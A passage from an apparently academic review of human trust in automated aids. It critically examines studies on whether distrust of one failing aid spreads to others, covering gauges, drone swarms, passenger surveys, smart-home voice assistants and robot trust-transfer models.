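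Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) returned to the question in an online study, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*. They controlled statistically for the number of targets each swarm found, so poor results alone could not explain a loss of trust. People still intended to rely less on swarms with more degraded robots. They also thought those swarms were worse at staying together, avoiding obstacles, finding targets and exploring the terrain efficiently.

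Capiola and colleagues interpret this as support for system-wide trust. It is weaker support than the gauge experiments offer, because participants rated the swarm as a whole rather than rating its healthy members separately. Someone who trusted every healthy robot completely and every degraded one not at all would still trust a swarm less as the number of degraded robots rose. Controlling for the number of targets found does not remove this problem. A swarm that has lost half its robots but finds just as many targets has less spare capacity for the next search, so lower confidence in it is reasonable.

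### Students, pilots and a small circle of authors

Stephen Rice is an author of all the gauge studies. Keller and Rice's experiment appeared as both a conference paper and a journal article. The two four-gauge papers have closely matching designs, as do the two eight-gauge papers. The six publications may therefore report as few as three experiments, all with similar tasks.

The drone studies by Walliser and colleagues and by Jackson make it unlikely that the effect is limited to those tasks. Ross had also found an influence between aids the year before Keller and Rice published, but people in Ross's simulated building search still adjusted their trust and dependence to each aid's actual reliability. Their trust in the different aids therefore merged only partly, if at all, whereas Keller and Rice inferred a single level of trust for the whole system.

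Most of the evidence on contagion comes from people who were new to the task. Hamdan's participants, for example, had a slideshow and one three-minute practice run, far less training than the pasteurisation operators received. This could matter because responses to automation can change with experience. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 people combined a tracking task with threat detection, with help from an imperfect aid. Their compliance, reliance and performance all increased significantly as they gained experience over the four quarters of the experiment.

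Schuler and Yang used one aid, so their experiment cannot show whether people learn to treat several aids differently. But averaging over a whole session would hide this learning. If people pool the aids' records only until they know each aid better, contagion should be strongest in the first quarter and then fade. If experience just makes them depend more on every aid, the difference in how they treat good and bad aids will stay much the same. Analysing the gauge and drone experiments by quarter would distinguish these possibilities.

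An experiment with fighter pilots gives some reason to think that expertise matters. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, who also worked on the swarm studies, and his colleagues tested whether contagion occurs in a realistic cockpit simulator. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust*, describes the experiment for the news site PsyPost. Thirteen experienced pilots, some retired, flew six scenarios with four drones in each. They watched the drones for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target.

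Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable drone. Each pilot judged 12 reliable drones that flew with an unreliable one and eight that flew only with other reliable drones. The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce trust in the reliable ones. The pilots were busy, and Rice and Geels had found contagion without a second task, so workload alone is a poor explanation for when distrust spreads.

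With only thirteen participants, however, the experiment may have missed a real effect, and Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication. Besides having more expertise than earlier participants, the pilots used a more realistic simulator and had a different task. Lyons and colleagues would need to test novices in the same scenarios to find out whether flying experience kept the pilots' distrust from spreading.

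## Passenger and driver surveys about imagined failures

The fighter pilots and the people watching gauges could see each aid at work before they judged it. In other studies, researchers asked members of the public to imagine a single failure on a flight or a drive and then rate other devices whose performance they knew nothing about. Participants trusted those devices less too. The result has held up in several samples, but it is hard to interpret, because someone who knows nothing about a device may have good reason to judge it by the condition of the equipment around it.

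### Oxygen masks that drop by mistake

Winter, Rice and Reid (2014), in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, surveyed 98 people from European countries through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. All participants imagined being on a four-hour commercial flight. In the failure version, an alarm sounds and oxygen masks drop. The pilot then announces that the masks' automation failed and that there is no emergency. A control group read the story without this incident.

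Both groups rated their trust in the automation that operates the oxygen masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat video monitor, on a scale from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust). Each person read only one version, so the evidence is a difference between two groups, not a change in the same people's ratings after a failure.

People who read about the failure trusted the devices less. In most cases, trust in the other devices was lower by nearly as much as trust in the masks. Respondents seem to have merged the devices, judging the aircraft as a single unit, but they could also have rushed and ticked the same box five times in a row, which would produce the same answers.

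Rice and colleagues gave the same story to 94 people in the United States and a different one to another 120. In the second story, the low-fuel warning light comes on during a four-hour trip in a rental car, but the driver stops and finds the tank almost full. The 120 people who read it rated the warning light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

The table gives two results from each survey as partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after excluding variation due to the other factors. The last column covers the interaction between failure and device, which tests whether the failure lowered trust in some devices more than in others.

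| Survey | People | Effect of the failure on trust | Difference in effect between devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen masks, Europe | 98 | .09 | .02 (not significant, p = .066) |
| Oxygen masks, United States | 94 | .37 | .29 |
| Low-fuel light, United States | 120 | .33 | .30 |

In both American surveys, the difference between devices was large and statistically significant, so respondents did not simply merge their ratings. These results fit partial contagion better and count against a common statement of the theory. For example, Mehta (2015) writes in *System Wide Trust Contagion Effect* that the theory predicts "merging of trust levels of independent components".

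The column for the overall effect is weaker evidence of contagion than it appears, because it includes the device that failed. If trust in the masks fell by four points and trust in the other four devices did not change, average trust would still fall by 0.8 points, so the overall effect could be significant even if distrust had not spread. Rice and colleagues report lower trust in the other devices, but a separate test on those four would have been more convincing. Mehta and Rice later ran such a test on a larger sample.

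It is unclear why the same story had a much weaker and more uniform effect in Europe than in the United States. *Trust in systems* (Atchley, Barr and colleagues, 2024), a review that sets out 17 unresolved questions, describes many inconsistencies in research on trust, in which it includes work on contagion. However, the basic finding does not depend on one sample. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation* (Winter, Rice and colleagues, 2016) reported the effect for both aircraft and rental cars among 782 people in the United States and India.

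In both stories, the device gives a false alarm. The eight-gauge experiments found that false alarms spread distrust further than misses do, so the surveys tested only the more contagious kind of error. A survey comparing the two kinds would need stories of equal severity, because a miss in which oxygen masks failed to drop in a real emergency would be far more dangerous than a false alarm.

### Who trusts the other devices least

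Rice and colleagues also used stepwise regression to find out what kind of person is prone to contagion. This procedure starts with a list of possible predictors and keeps only those that improve the prediction. The list for the flight survey had twelve, including age, gender, income, education, fear of flying and knowledge of automated devices. In both surveys, the only predictor that remained was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail.

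| Survey | Device rated | Standardised coefficient | Variance explained | *t* | *t* squared | Printed *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Failed device | .403 | 16% | 3.02 | 9.12 | 9.13 |
| Flight | Other devices | .453 | 21% | 3.48 | 12.11 | 12.14 |
| Rental car | Failed device | .381 | 15% | 3.16 | 9.99 | 14.55 |
| Rental car | Other devices | .428 | 18% | 3.64 | 13.25 | 19.80 |

With a single predictor, *F* should equal the square of *t*. It does in the flight survey, apart from rounding, but not in the rental-car survey. In that survey, the coefficients, *t* values and percentages of variance agree with one another, so the two *F* values are probably misreported. Correcting them would leave both results significant.

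A more serious problem is how Rice and colleagues calculated each person's loss of trust. They had no earlier rating from the people who read about the failure, so they subtracted each person's rating from the control group's average. Because that average is the same for everyone, the subtraction reverses the order of the ratings but adds no information about how much any individual's trust changed. Someone who has always distrusted machines would appear to have lost a great deal of trust.

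The regression shows that people who dislike failures gave low ratings after reading about one. They may be more prone to contagion, or they may trust automation less in general. The control group's answers could help distinguish these explanations. If negative feeling predicted equally low ratings among people who had read about no failure, the regression result would not be evidence of contagion.

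The samples were too small to support Rice and colleagues' further conclusion that the effect appears regardless of gender, ethnicity, age and income. Judging by the statistics, 49 people read the failure version of the flight story, and in a group of that size a correlation must reach about .28 to be significant. A characteristic that explained 7% of the variation in trust could easily have gone unnoticed.

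### From machines to people and back

In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice extended the oxygen-mask survey to include trust in people. Their 392 respondents, half from the United States and half from India, rated the same five devices, along with the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. Respondents trusted both the devices and the people less after the imagined failure. The effect was only slightly smaller when the masks were left out of the analysis (partial eta squared of .18, compared with .21 with them included). This is the best evidence from the surveys that distrust spreads beyond the device that failed.

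Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, tested the opposite direction with 400 people from the same two countries. In their story, the aircraft begins an unexpected descent, and the pilot announces that he made an error and will correct it. Respondents who read this trusted both the other people and the devices less. With the pilot excluded, the effect size (partial eta squared) was .19.

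A contrast effect would have raised trust in the devices, but trust did not rise. Mehta and colleagues consider this their most important finding and infer that passengers are not ready for more automated aircraft. That inference goes too far, because no one in the survey chose between a flight with pilots and one without.

The two surveys together also give some evidence about which parts of a system lose the most trust. The next table shows the correlation between reading about a failure and trust in everything except the device or person that failed. A more negative number means a stronger association with lower trust.

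| Failure | Respondents | Trust in devices | Trust in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen masks | United States | −.52 | −.44 |
| Oxygen masks | India | −.35 | −.32 |
| Pilot | United States | −.48 | −.55 |
| Pilot | India | −.26 | −.36 |

Distrust seems to spread more easily among devices or among people than between the two. The association was stronger for other devices when a device failed, and for other people when a person failed. The differences are modest, but they are in the same direction in both countries, and in each survey the failure's effect differed significantly between devices and people.

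Distrust could spread between parts of a system because they are similar or because they are functionally related, meaning that one depends on the other or they work together on a task. A co-pilot resembles a pilot and also works beside one, so a loss of trust in the co-pilot could come from either relationship. Earlier results weakly favour similarity. Distrust spread between the eight gauges, which were alike but independent. In the small pasteurisation experiments, it did not spread from the pump to the valve it fed, which did a different job. A survey could separate the two explanations by asking about a similar device with no connection to the failed one, such as a mask unit on another aircraft, and about a dissimilar device that shares the failed one's power supply.

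Americans reacted more strongly than Indians in both surveys. After the mask failure, for example, their average feeling about the flight was 2.46 points lower than in the control group, compared with 1.54 points for Indians. Mehta and Rice suggest that people in a more collectivist society are readier to trust. Americans may also use the ends of a rating scale more freely, which would raise their ratings without a failure and lower them with one. Two countries are too few to decide between these explanations. Some of the printed statistics on national differences also contain errors. Mehta and Rice report a p value below .001 for one interaction involving country, but its *F* value of 4.43 corresponds to about .04.

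### Does emotion spread the distrust?

Both surveys about people and devices asked respondents how they felt about the flight. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable could affect another through a third. If a failure lowers trust by making people feel bad, the link between failure and trust should shrink when the analysis holds feelings constant.

Among Americans rating the other devices after the mask failure, accounting for feelings reduced the link from −.524 to −.130, which was no longer significant. Feelings therefore accounted for about three quarters of the link. Among Indians, it fell from −.349 to −.178, so feelings accounted for about half. After the pilot's error, the remaining link for devices was close to zero in both countries.

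Mehta and Rice call mediation complete when the remaining link is not significant, and partial when it is. These labels exaggerate small differences. Among Indian respondents, mediation counted as complete for trust in people, where the remaining link was −.138 (p = .052), but as partial for trust in devices, where it was −.178 (p = .012).

Mehta and colleagues conclude that respondents were "influenced by emotions rather than logic", but the analysis cannot show this. Respondents reported feelings and trust in the same questionnaire, so distrust may have caused the bad feelings, or a judgement may have caused both. For example, someone who concludes from the falling masks that the airline neglects its aircraft will probably feel worse about the flight and trust the landing gear less. Feelings would then appear to explain the loss of trust, even though the person had reasoned sensibly from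 the evidence.

### One failure as evidence of poor maintenance

The main objection to the surveys is that losing trust in the other devices may be reasonable. Two devices can be mechanically independent and still depend on the same mechanics, inspection schedule and budget. A passenger who knows nothing else about the aircraft has only the failed oxygen masks as evidence of how well the airline looks after it. Rice and colleagues stress that trust in the other devices fell although respondents had no information about their reliability, and they take this as a sign of how robust the effect is. Winter, Rice and Reid call it to some extent illogical to presume that the failed component is related to the others.

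An invented example shows how strong that evidence could be. Suppose an airline makes a million flights, 900,000 on well-maintained aircraft and 100,000 on neglected ones. Masks drop by mistake on one in 10,000 of the well-maintained flights, or 90 flights, and on one in 1,000 of the neglected flights, or 100 flights. A passenger who sees the masks drop by mistake should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the aircraft is neglected from 10% to 53%. If neglect also makes a landing-gear fault ten times as likely, their estimate of that risk should roughly triple, even though the masks and the landing gear are not connected.

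The landing gear could still be very safe. If it fails once in 100,000 flights on a well-maintained aircraft, the passenger's estimate of the risk should rise from about two in 100,000 to about six. The points on the trust scale, which runs from −3 to +3, do not correspond to any level of risk, so the surveys can show that trust fell by one point but not that it fell too far.

Some of the results fit the objection well. The maintenance manager is responsible for keeping the masks in order, so ordinary blame explains the lower trust in that person without contagion. The same applies to the chief executive, whom passengers may hold responsible for the airline's safety culture, as Mehta and Rice suggest. In the driving story, a rental company that hands over a car with a faulty warning light may well have neglected the brakes too.

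The survey about the pilot's error is harder to explain in this way, since a mistaken descent is little evidence of how well the landing gear is maintained. But a broader version of the objection still applies, because an airline that trains its pilots badly may also maintain its aircraft badly. Respondents could also have doubted the announcement and suspected that the autopilot had caused the descent.

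### What the objection leaves standing

The objection does not apply to the gauge experiments, in which people depended less on reliable aids even though they could observe how each one performed. Winter, Rice and Reid note that participants in Rice and Geels's four-gauge experiment had accurate, detailed information about every aid's reliability, and distrust still spread. Lopez and colleagues also found contagion among people who had used each component of a system, when the components shared one voice. Ignorance of the other devices therefore can't fully explain contagion. It may still explain much of the contagion in the surveys, and the experienced pilots Dolan describes, who could watch each drone for errors, did distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones.

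The surveys are more informative about first impressions. Passengers and drivers rarely see each device's record and may know of only one conspicuous failure. People in that position extend some of their distrust to other machines and even to the staff. Their behaviour might differ from their ratings, as it did in Hamdan's swarm experiment. Rice and colleagues expect behaviour to follow the same pattern as the ratings, but acknowledge that their surveys did not test this.

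Researchers could change the story slightly to test how much of the loss of trust is reasonable inference. They could tell some respondents that a passenger's spilled drink had shorted the switch for the masks, and that engineers had just inspected every other device and found no faults. If trust in the landing gear still fell, poor maintenance could not justify the drop. They could also ask about the same model of aircraft at another airline, and about a different model at the same airline, to help tell whether respondents doubt the aircraft's design or how the company runs its fleet.

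## Experiments that tried to keep aids separate in the operator's mind

If distrust spreads because people see several aids as one thing, designers might stop it by making the aids look or sound different, or by telling people which aid is at fault. Researchers have tried both. Information about each drone's accuracy helped people tell the drones apart but did not fully keep distrust from spreading to the reliable ones, and changing the drones' appearance made no difference. In a simulated smart home with a single voice assistant, people's trust in the aids that still worked rose after another aid began to fail.

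### Different colours, shapes and names

Gestalt psychology studies how people see separate items as a group, for instance because the items look alike or move together. *The Effect of Gestalt Psychology on the System-Wide Trust Strategy in Automation* (Bean, Rice and Keller, 2011) applied this idea to automated aids in a flight simulation. According to Lopez and colleagues, participants adopted a system-wide strategy and performed worse with every aid, whatever its reliability. This is evidence that contagion harms performance, but it gives designers no reason to think that visual grouping can prevent it.

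In a 2018 experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, Kluck and colleagues tested how visual differences between aids affect trust. Participants identified targets with the help of four drones. The drones looked alike for half of the participants and differed in colour, wing shape and size for the other half. Trust ratings and compliance pointed to system-wide trust in both groups.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the differences but still thought of each drone as just another drone. The participants may also have been right to ignore the differences, because a drone's colour and wings don't affect how well it identifies a target. Anyone who assumed that all four drones identified targets in the same way had no reason to judge them separately. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a final report to the US Air Force's research office, Shaw (2022)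 makes the related point that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only when the parts of a system have different functions.

In the experiment with fighter pilots, the researchers also tried to set the drones apart, this time with different names and hints that they had different capabilities. Dolan reports that this had no significant effect on the pilots' trust. Joseph Lyons, who led the research, was surprised and thought the scenario might not have given pilots enough need for the differences. The pilots also showed no significant contagion in the first place, so the experiment could not show whether distinct names reduce it.

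### Telling people which drone makes mistakes

In Shaw's experiment, some participants knew from the start which aid was at fault, whereas a new colour scheme leaves people to work that out themselves. Each of the 161 students supervised four simulated drones, as in the experiment by Walliser and colleagues. They could accept the software's label for a target or first view a photograph for up to two and a half seconds.

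For some participants, one drone's labels were right 70% of the time and the other three made no errors. For the rest, all four drones were perfect. In each condition, some people learned every drone's accuracy before they began and received feedback after each response, while others received neither. Shaw lists the 2016 paper by Walliser and colleagues among the publications from the same grant, and the set-ups match closely, so the two probably describe one experiment and should not count as independent evidence.

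Uninformed participants who had a faulty drone trusted all four drones about equally and verified their labels about equally often. Informed participants rated the faulty drone clearly lower than the others. But Walliser and colleagues found that informed participants still trusted the perfect drones less when the fourth was inaccurate, so performance information seems to have turned something close to merging into partial contagion.

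The uninformed group may have rated the drones alike simply because they didn't know which one was faulty. To identify it, they had to open photographs, spot wrong labels in a couple of seconds and remember which drone had produced them. Participants who accepted labels without opening the photographs learned nothing about any of the drones.

It is harder to explain why informed participants made errors with the three perfect drones, since they could have scored 100% on those by accepting every label without looking. Information improved accuracy only slightly, and Shaw found much the same pattern of errors with and without it. Perhaps checking became a habit. Someone who opens every photograph from the faulty drone may also open the others, and a brief glimpse may persuade them to overrule a correct label. One drone's errors would then harm performance with the other three even if participants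 still trusted them.

Participants may instead have doubted the accuracy figures. An experimenter could test this by asking them at the end how often each drone had been right. If someone answers "always" for a drone whose labels they kept checking, habit is the better explanation.

Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of a system's performance may not be enough to remove the effect. The experiment gave accuracy figures and feedback together, so it cannot show which one separated the trust ratings. This matters to designers because a manufacturer can print an accuracy figure for each aid, but feedback after every decision requires a person or system that can supply the right answer.

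### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried a more social way to distinguish aids, giving each one its own name and voice, and tested whether people would then judge each aid on its own record. They based this on research from the 1990s, which had found that people can treat several voices from one computer as several speakers.

Eighty-seven students completed the experiment, and the analysis covers the 82 with complete data. On each trial, a list told them how bright to make the lights in the living room, bedroom, kitchen and dining room of an imaginary house. They could set each room with a slider on a simulated phone or leave it to a voice assistant. Half of the participants had one assistant for all four rooms, and the rest had a different assistant for each room. After each trial, an assistant announced whether it had set the lights correctly in the rooms it had handled. For rooms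 they had set by hand, participants got only a text message.

All four lighting aids worked perfectly for the first 12 trials, after which participants rated their trust in each one from 0 to 100. Over the next 48 trials, the living-room aid was right 60% of the time and the others remained perfect. Participants then rated their trust again. For each period, the table shows average trust in each aid and the share of trials on which participants used it.

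| Measure and room | One voice, all aids reliable | One voice, living-room aid failing | Four voices, all aids reliable | Four voices, living-room aid failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust: bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Trust: kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Trust: dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |
| Use: living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use: bedroom | 35% | 51% | 38% | 35% |
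| Use: kitchen | 34% | 52% | 36% | 35% |
| Use: dining room | 34% | 50% | 35% | 34% |

With one voice, trust in the living-room aid fell by 26 points, while trust in the three reliable aids rose by 18 to 23 points. With four voices, trust in the living-room aid fell by 21 points, and the small drops for the other three were not statistically significant. The number of voices significantly affected this pattern (p = .002).

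Lopez and colleagues conclude that one voice encouraged system-wide trust and four voices encouraged component-specific trust. They count any influence between aids as system-wide trust, so their conclusion follows if the failing aid caused the rise in trust in the working lights. But this rise is a contrast effect, the opposite of the contagion found in the gauge and drone experiments. A designer who read only that a single voice "promotes system-wide trust" might wrongly expect it to make people abandon working lights.

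The four-voice result is also weaker evidence than it looks that participants judged each aid separately. Individual ratings varied so much that each group average has a standard error of about six points. A drop of two to four points in trust in the sound aids could be chance, or mild contagion that 41 people were too few to detect.

### Which group told the aids apart better?

The extra voices were meant to help people discriminate between the aids, but they narrowed the gap in trust between sound and failing aids. At the end of the experiment, the one-voice group trusted the sound aids 44 points more than the failing living-room aid, while the four-voice group trusted them only 18 points more. The aids' actual reliability differed by 40 points, although trust ratings and percentages of correct actions are not directly comparable.

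The failing aid hardly changed the four-voice group's trust in each working aid, as component-specific trust requires. But the one-voice group had higher functional specificity, because its trust differed more between good and bad aids. If the aim is for people to use the aids that work and avoid the one that doesn't, these ratings suggest that a single voice is better.

In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, average use of the three sound aids rose from 34% of trials to 51% in the group that heard one voice, but slipped from 36% to 35% in the group that heard four. The overall increase they report for the sound aids came entirely from the one-voice group. These averages suggest that the number of voices affected how people used the aids, although Lopez and colleagues report that it did not.

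The finding of no effect (p = .295) comes from a test of whether differences *between rooms* changed more in one group than in the other. That test would largely miss a general increase in one group's use of the aids. Lopez and colleagues don't report a separate test for such a change, and use varied widely from person to person, so the difference between the groups could still be due to chance. But it is too large to support a claim that the two groups behaved alike.

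The groups differed in their exposure to the aids, which weakens the researchers' argument that similar use rules out exposure as an explanation for the differences in trust. Participants heard an assistant report on a room only after handing the room over. At the average rates of use, someone in the one-voice group heard about 24 successes from each sound aid over the last 48 trials, compared with about 17 in the four-voice group. Greater exposure could have raised trust, or greater trust could have led people to use the aids more.

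### Why did trust in the sound aids rise?

Participants may have been slow to learn how good the aids were. After the first 12 trials, average trust was about 46 out of 100, although every aid had been perfect. Participants had used each aid on roughly a third of those trials, so they had received only about four results from each. As they saw more successes, their trust in the reliable aids might have risen whether or not the living-room aid failed.

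Lopez and colleagues consider slow learning, which they describe as better calibration, and reject it because trust in aids of constant reliability changed while another aid got worse. But slow learning would also cause such a change, so this result doesn't rule it out. The four-voice group does provide evidence against slow learning, because those participants also heard many more successes and their trust in the sound aids did not rise.

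The experiment needed a group in which all four aids stayed perfect for 60 trials, to show whether the failing aid caused the rise in trust. If trust in that group also rose to about 65 with one voice, the failing aid was not the cause, but if it stayed near 46, the rise was a true contrast effect. Lopez and colleagues propose a longer study with constant reliability to test this.

The assistants' announcements suggest another explanation, which the experiment did not test. Whenever the living-room lights were wrong, the assistant admitted it. In the one-voice group, the same assistant reported on every room, so its admissions gave people a reason to believe it when it reported success in the kitchen. In the four-voice group, the kitchen assistant never admitted an error, so people had less evidence that it would. The one-voice group may therefore have trusted the reliable aids more because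 the assistant had been honest about failures. If so, the rise in trust should disappear when a neutral display of the actual light levels replaces the spoken reports.

Ross's experiment is better suited to detecting contrast because it compared aids in mixed pairs with equally reliable aids in matched pairs. Participants had the same opportunity to learn about a 95% aid whether its partner was right 95% or 75% of the time, so slow learning alone could not produce a difference between the pairs. The partner's reliability did bias trust and dependence, but the direction depended on the type of agent. Lopez and colleagues cite the experiment as an earlier case of people trusting a reliable aid more when it had an unreliable partner.

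They also use it to suggest that human-like features might explain why their failing aid raised trust when earlier ones had lowered it. Their data make this doubtful, because both groups heard human-sounding assistants and the group with more of them showed no rise. The experiment compared one assistant with four and had no group with voiceless aids, so it could not measure the effect of a human voice. Ross varied whether a teammate seemed human, and found that people were less likely to agree with a human who had just made an obvious mistake than with a robot that had made the same one. A human-like aid may therefore lose more trust through its own errors, regardless of how it affects trust in other aids.

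### Why the process-control and aviation results disagree

The process-control and aviation experiments differ in many ways, any of which might explain their conflicting results. Researchers have deliberately varied only some of these factors.

| Possible explanation | Has an experiment with several aids varied it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and information | Yes | They separated trust ratings for the drones but did not remove contagion |
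| Perceived unity of the aids | Yes | Appearance made no difference to trust in drones; the number of assistants changed trust in lighting aids; the type of agent changed the direction of influence in a building search |
| Exposure time | No, only comparisons between studies | Experiments that lasted several days found less spread than most one-session experiments |
| Workload and freedom to choose | No, only comparisons between studies | A self-paced task with no penalties produced no clear contagion |
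| Expertise | No, only comparisons between studies | Fighter pilots showed no significant contagion; most students did |

Feedback has had the fairest test, but it does not resolve the conflict. Plant operators could see how a bad pump affected the vat's level, which might have helped them limit their distrust to that pump. But students who knew each drone's accuracy and got feedback on every response still showed contagion, as did people who got feedback in the four-gauge task. Feedback probably reduces the spread of distrust but isn't enough to stop it.

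The results on perceived unity are mixed, partly because the experiments varied different things. These ranged from superficial features, such as colour and wing shape, to names and voices that suggest separate assistants, to the difference between a human teammate and a robot. Cues seem to have mattered more when they implied a separate mind or mechanism, but this pattern comes from three very different tasks. A robot swarm is at the other extreme, since its members move as a group. Capiola and colleagues recommend that displays show a swarm's performance and its health, to keep people from abandoning a swarm that still works or trusting one that is failing. Such a display might also let operators see which robots had degraded, which an overall impression of the swarm conceals.

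None of these experiments varied whether the aids did different jobs, as the pump and the valve did. Researchers could test this by giving people four aids of the same make and appearance that either monitor four identical gauges or do four unrelated jobs. If distrust spread less between aids with unrelated jobs, that would explain much of the plant results. However, similar jobs are evidently not enough to cause contagion. The four lighting aids did the same job in different rooms, yet when all four shared one voice, the failure of one did not reduce trust in the others.

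### Time, pressure and practice

The evidence on length of exposure comes from a 2020 review by Lopez and Pak, *Does One Bad Machine Spoil the Bunch?* Lopez and colleagues cite it to note that most experiments on the subject used undergraduates with little experience of the system. Only three studies ran over several days: two by Lee and Moray, and a comparison of human and automated partners by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan. All three were among the few to support component-specific trust.

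All three also used process-control tasks, so we can't separate the effect of long exposure from the effects of other features of those tasks. The smart-home experiment is a partial counterexample, because it lasted less than an hour and still produced no clear contagion. Long exposure may help people judge aids separately, but it can't be necessary in every task.

Lopez and colleagues put more weight on what they call decisional freedom, a person's flexibility in deciding how to use automation. Many experiments that found contagion imposed a time limit, a hard main task or a second task. They argue that people under such pressure may feel that they can keep up only by depending on the automation completely, which makes it hard to treat each aid differently. The smart-home experiment had no time pressure and no penalty for mistakes. Participants rated their confidence in doing the task unaided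 at about 92 out of 100 and used the aids on fewer than half of the trials.

This argument explains only part of the aviation results. Pressure could lead people to depend completely on every aid and so treat good and bad aids alike, as in Keller and Rice's two-gauge task. But it would not explain why people start to reject advice from perfect aids, which is what contagion means in behaviour. Rice and Geels also still found contagion after removing the tracking task, and Shaw's participants were free to accept or check each label.

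Freedom to ignore the aids may have affected the results. When a task is easy to do by hand, people can ignore all the aids without penalty, and their trust ratings have few consequences. Trust in the lighting aids also started very low, so it had less room to fall than in a task where people start out trusting the aids. Adding a strict time limit to the smart-home task for half of the participants would test the effect of freedom directly. If contagion appeared only under the time limit, freedom to choose would be a good explanation for the difference between the lighting aids and the gauges.

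The fighter pilots provide some evidence that expertise helps operators keep aids separate. Their trust in the reliable drones held up, although Dolan reports that an unreliable one significantly increased their mental workload. Some familiarity with military systems does not seem to be enough. A 2019 experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, which Lopez and colleagues list among those that found contagion, tested military cadets who may have known something about the system. The cadets worked under time constraints, though, so the comparison with the pilots again involves more than expertise.

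Researchers could test the effect of practice on contagion without recruiting more pilots. One group of students would do the eight-gauge task every day for a week with the same faulty aid, and another group would do it once. If contagion faded over the week, the long training in the pasteurisation studies would become a much stronger explanation for their results. If it persisted, the difference between a pump and a valve would look more important than the training.

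## Whether success spreads as failure does: robot studies and formal models

In most of the aviation experiments, one aid failed and the researchers measured how trust in the others changed. Concern about general-purpose AI usually starts from a success, as when someone sees a system write working code and then has to decide how far to trust its advice about a medicine. We can't predict what that person will do from the findings on contagion, because a failure might easily lower trust in other aids and a success rarely raise it. Some research on robots is more directly relevant, because participants saw a machine succeed and then rated their trust in it for other tasks or their trust in other machines.

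### One robot, several tasks

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) asked 32 people to judge robots in two settings. In a laboratory resembling a studio apartment, a one-armed mobile robot picked up objects and navigated the room. In virtual reality, participants sat in the driver's seat of a simulated self-driving car that parked, merged into traffic and drove through junctions.

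Each setting had 12 tasks in two categories, such as picking up objects and indoor navigation. Participants sorted the tasks in each category into easier and harder ones. They rated from 1 to 7 their trust that the robot could do three of the tasks, then watched it attempt two others and rated the three again. The robot either succeeded at both or failed at both. Its failures were mild, such as not grasping an object or going to the wrong place.

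Trust depended strongly on the type of task. After the household demonstrations, participants' trust in a new task differed from their trust in the task they had watched by an average of 0.28 points if both tasks were in the same category, and 1.78 points if they were not. In both settings, the demonstrations also changed trust more for tasks in the same category as the one demonstrated than for tasks in other categories.

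Soh and colleagues conclude that trust also spread across categories, though less than within them, because the average change there was significantly above zero after both successes and failures. But they define change as an absolute difference, which is never negative, so if they tested those values, random variation between a person's two ratings would be enough to put the average above zero. The comparison between changes within and across categories is stronger evidence, because random variation affects both.

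The spread of trust also depended on perceived difficulty. People who saw the car succeed at a task extended their trust more readily to easier tasks (an average difference of 1.25 points) than to harder ones (2.43 points). Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for the household robot, but the averages in their text, 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, show the opposite and are probably swapped. Distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, but the result was not statistically significant. One participant reasoned that a robot unable to get around a stationary object could hardly follow a moving one.

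Participants also completed a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Their answers correlated very strongly (0.93 to 0.94) with trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as those they had watched, but only moderately (0.5 to 0.6) with trust in tasks from the other category. The questionnaire therefore mostly measured trust in the kind of task participants had just watched.

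### Predicting trust in an untried task

Many earlier mathematical models represented a person's trust in a machine as a single level. Soh and colleagues instead treat trust as a function that takes a description of a task and returns a level of trust for that task. Their first version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a few observations.

The model converts each description into 50 numbers that reflect the meanings of its words, then uses these to place the task in a space with three dimensions. The similarity of two tasks depends on the distance *d* between them:

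similarity = exp(−*d*²)

Similarity is 1 for two tasks at the same point, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. The model updates trust with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. When the robot succeeds at a task, trust rises in that task and in similar ones, by an amount that depends on how similar they are. A failure lowers trust in the same way. The researchers fitted the positions of the tasks to participants' ratings, so closeness reflects how people generalised and may have little to do with how the robot works.

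This similarity is the same in both directions, so it alone cannot explain why success spread more readily to easier tasks. Soh and colleagues therefore started the model with imaginary past successes and failures to represent the average person's earlier experience. They also built a neural network that learns how trust changes from the data, and a combined model that adds a learned correction to Bayes' rule.

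The researchers tested each model by hiding all the ratings for one task, fitting the model to the rest and using it to predict the hidden ratings. They repeated this for every task. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Household tasks | Driving tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trust never changes | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One level of trust for all tasks | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Gaussian process with imaginary experience | 0.164 | 0.186 |
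| Neural network | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Combined model | 0.156 | 0.163 |

Letting trust vary between tasks clearly improved the predictions, but the model with one level of trust achieved two thirds of the total improvement for household tasks and half of it for driving. Much of what people learned from a demonstration evidently applied to the robot as a whole.

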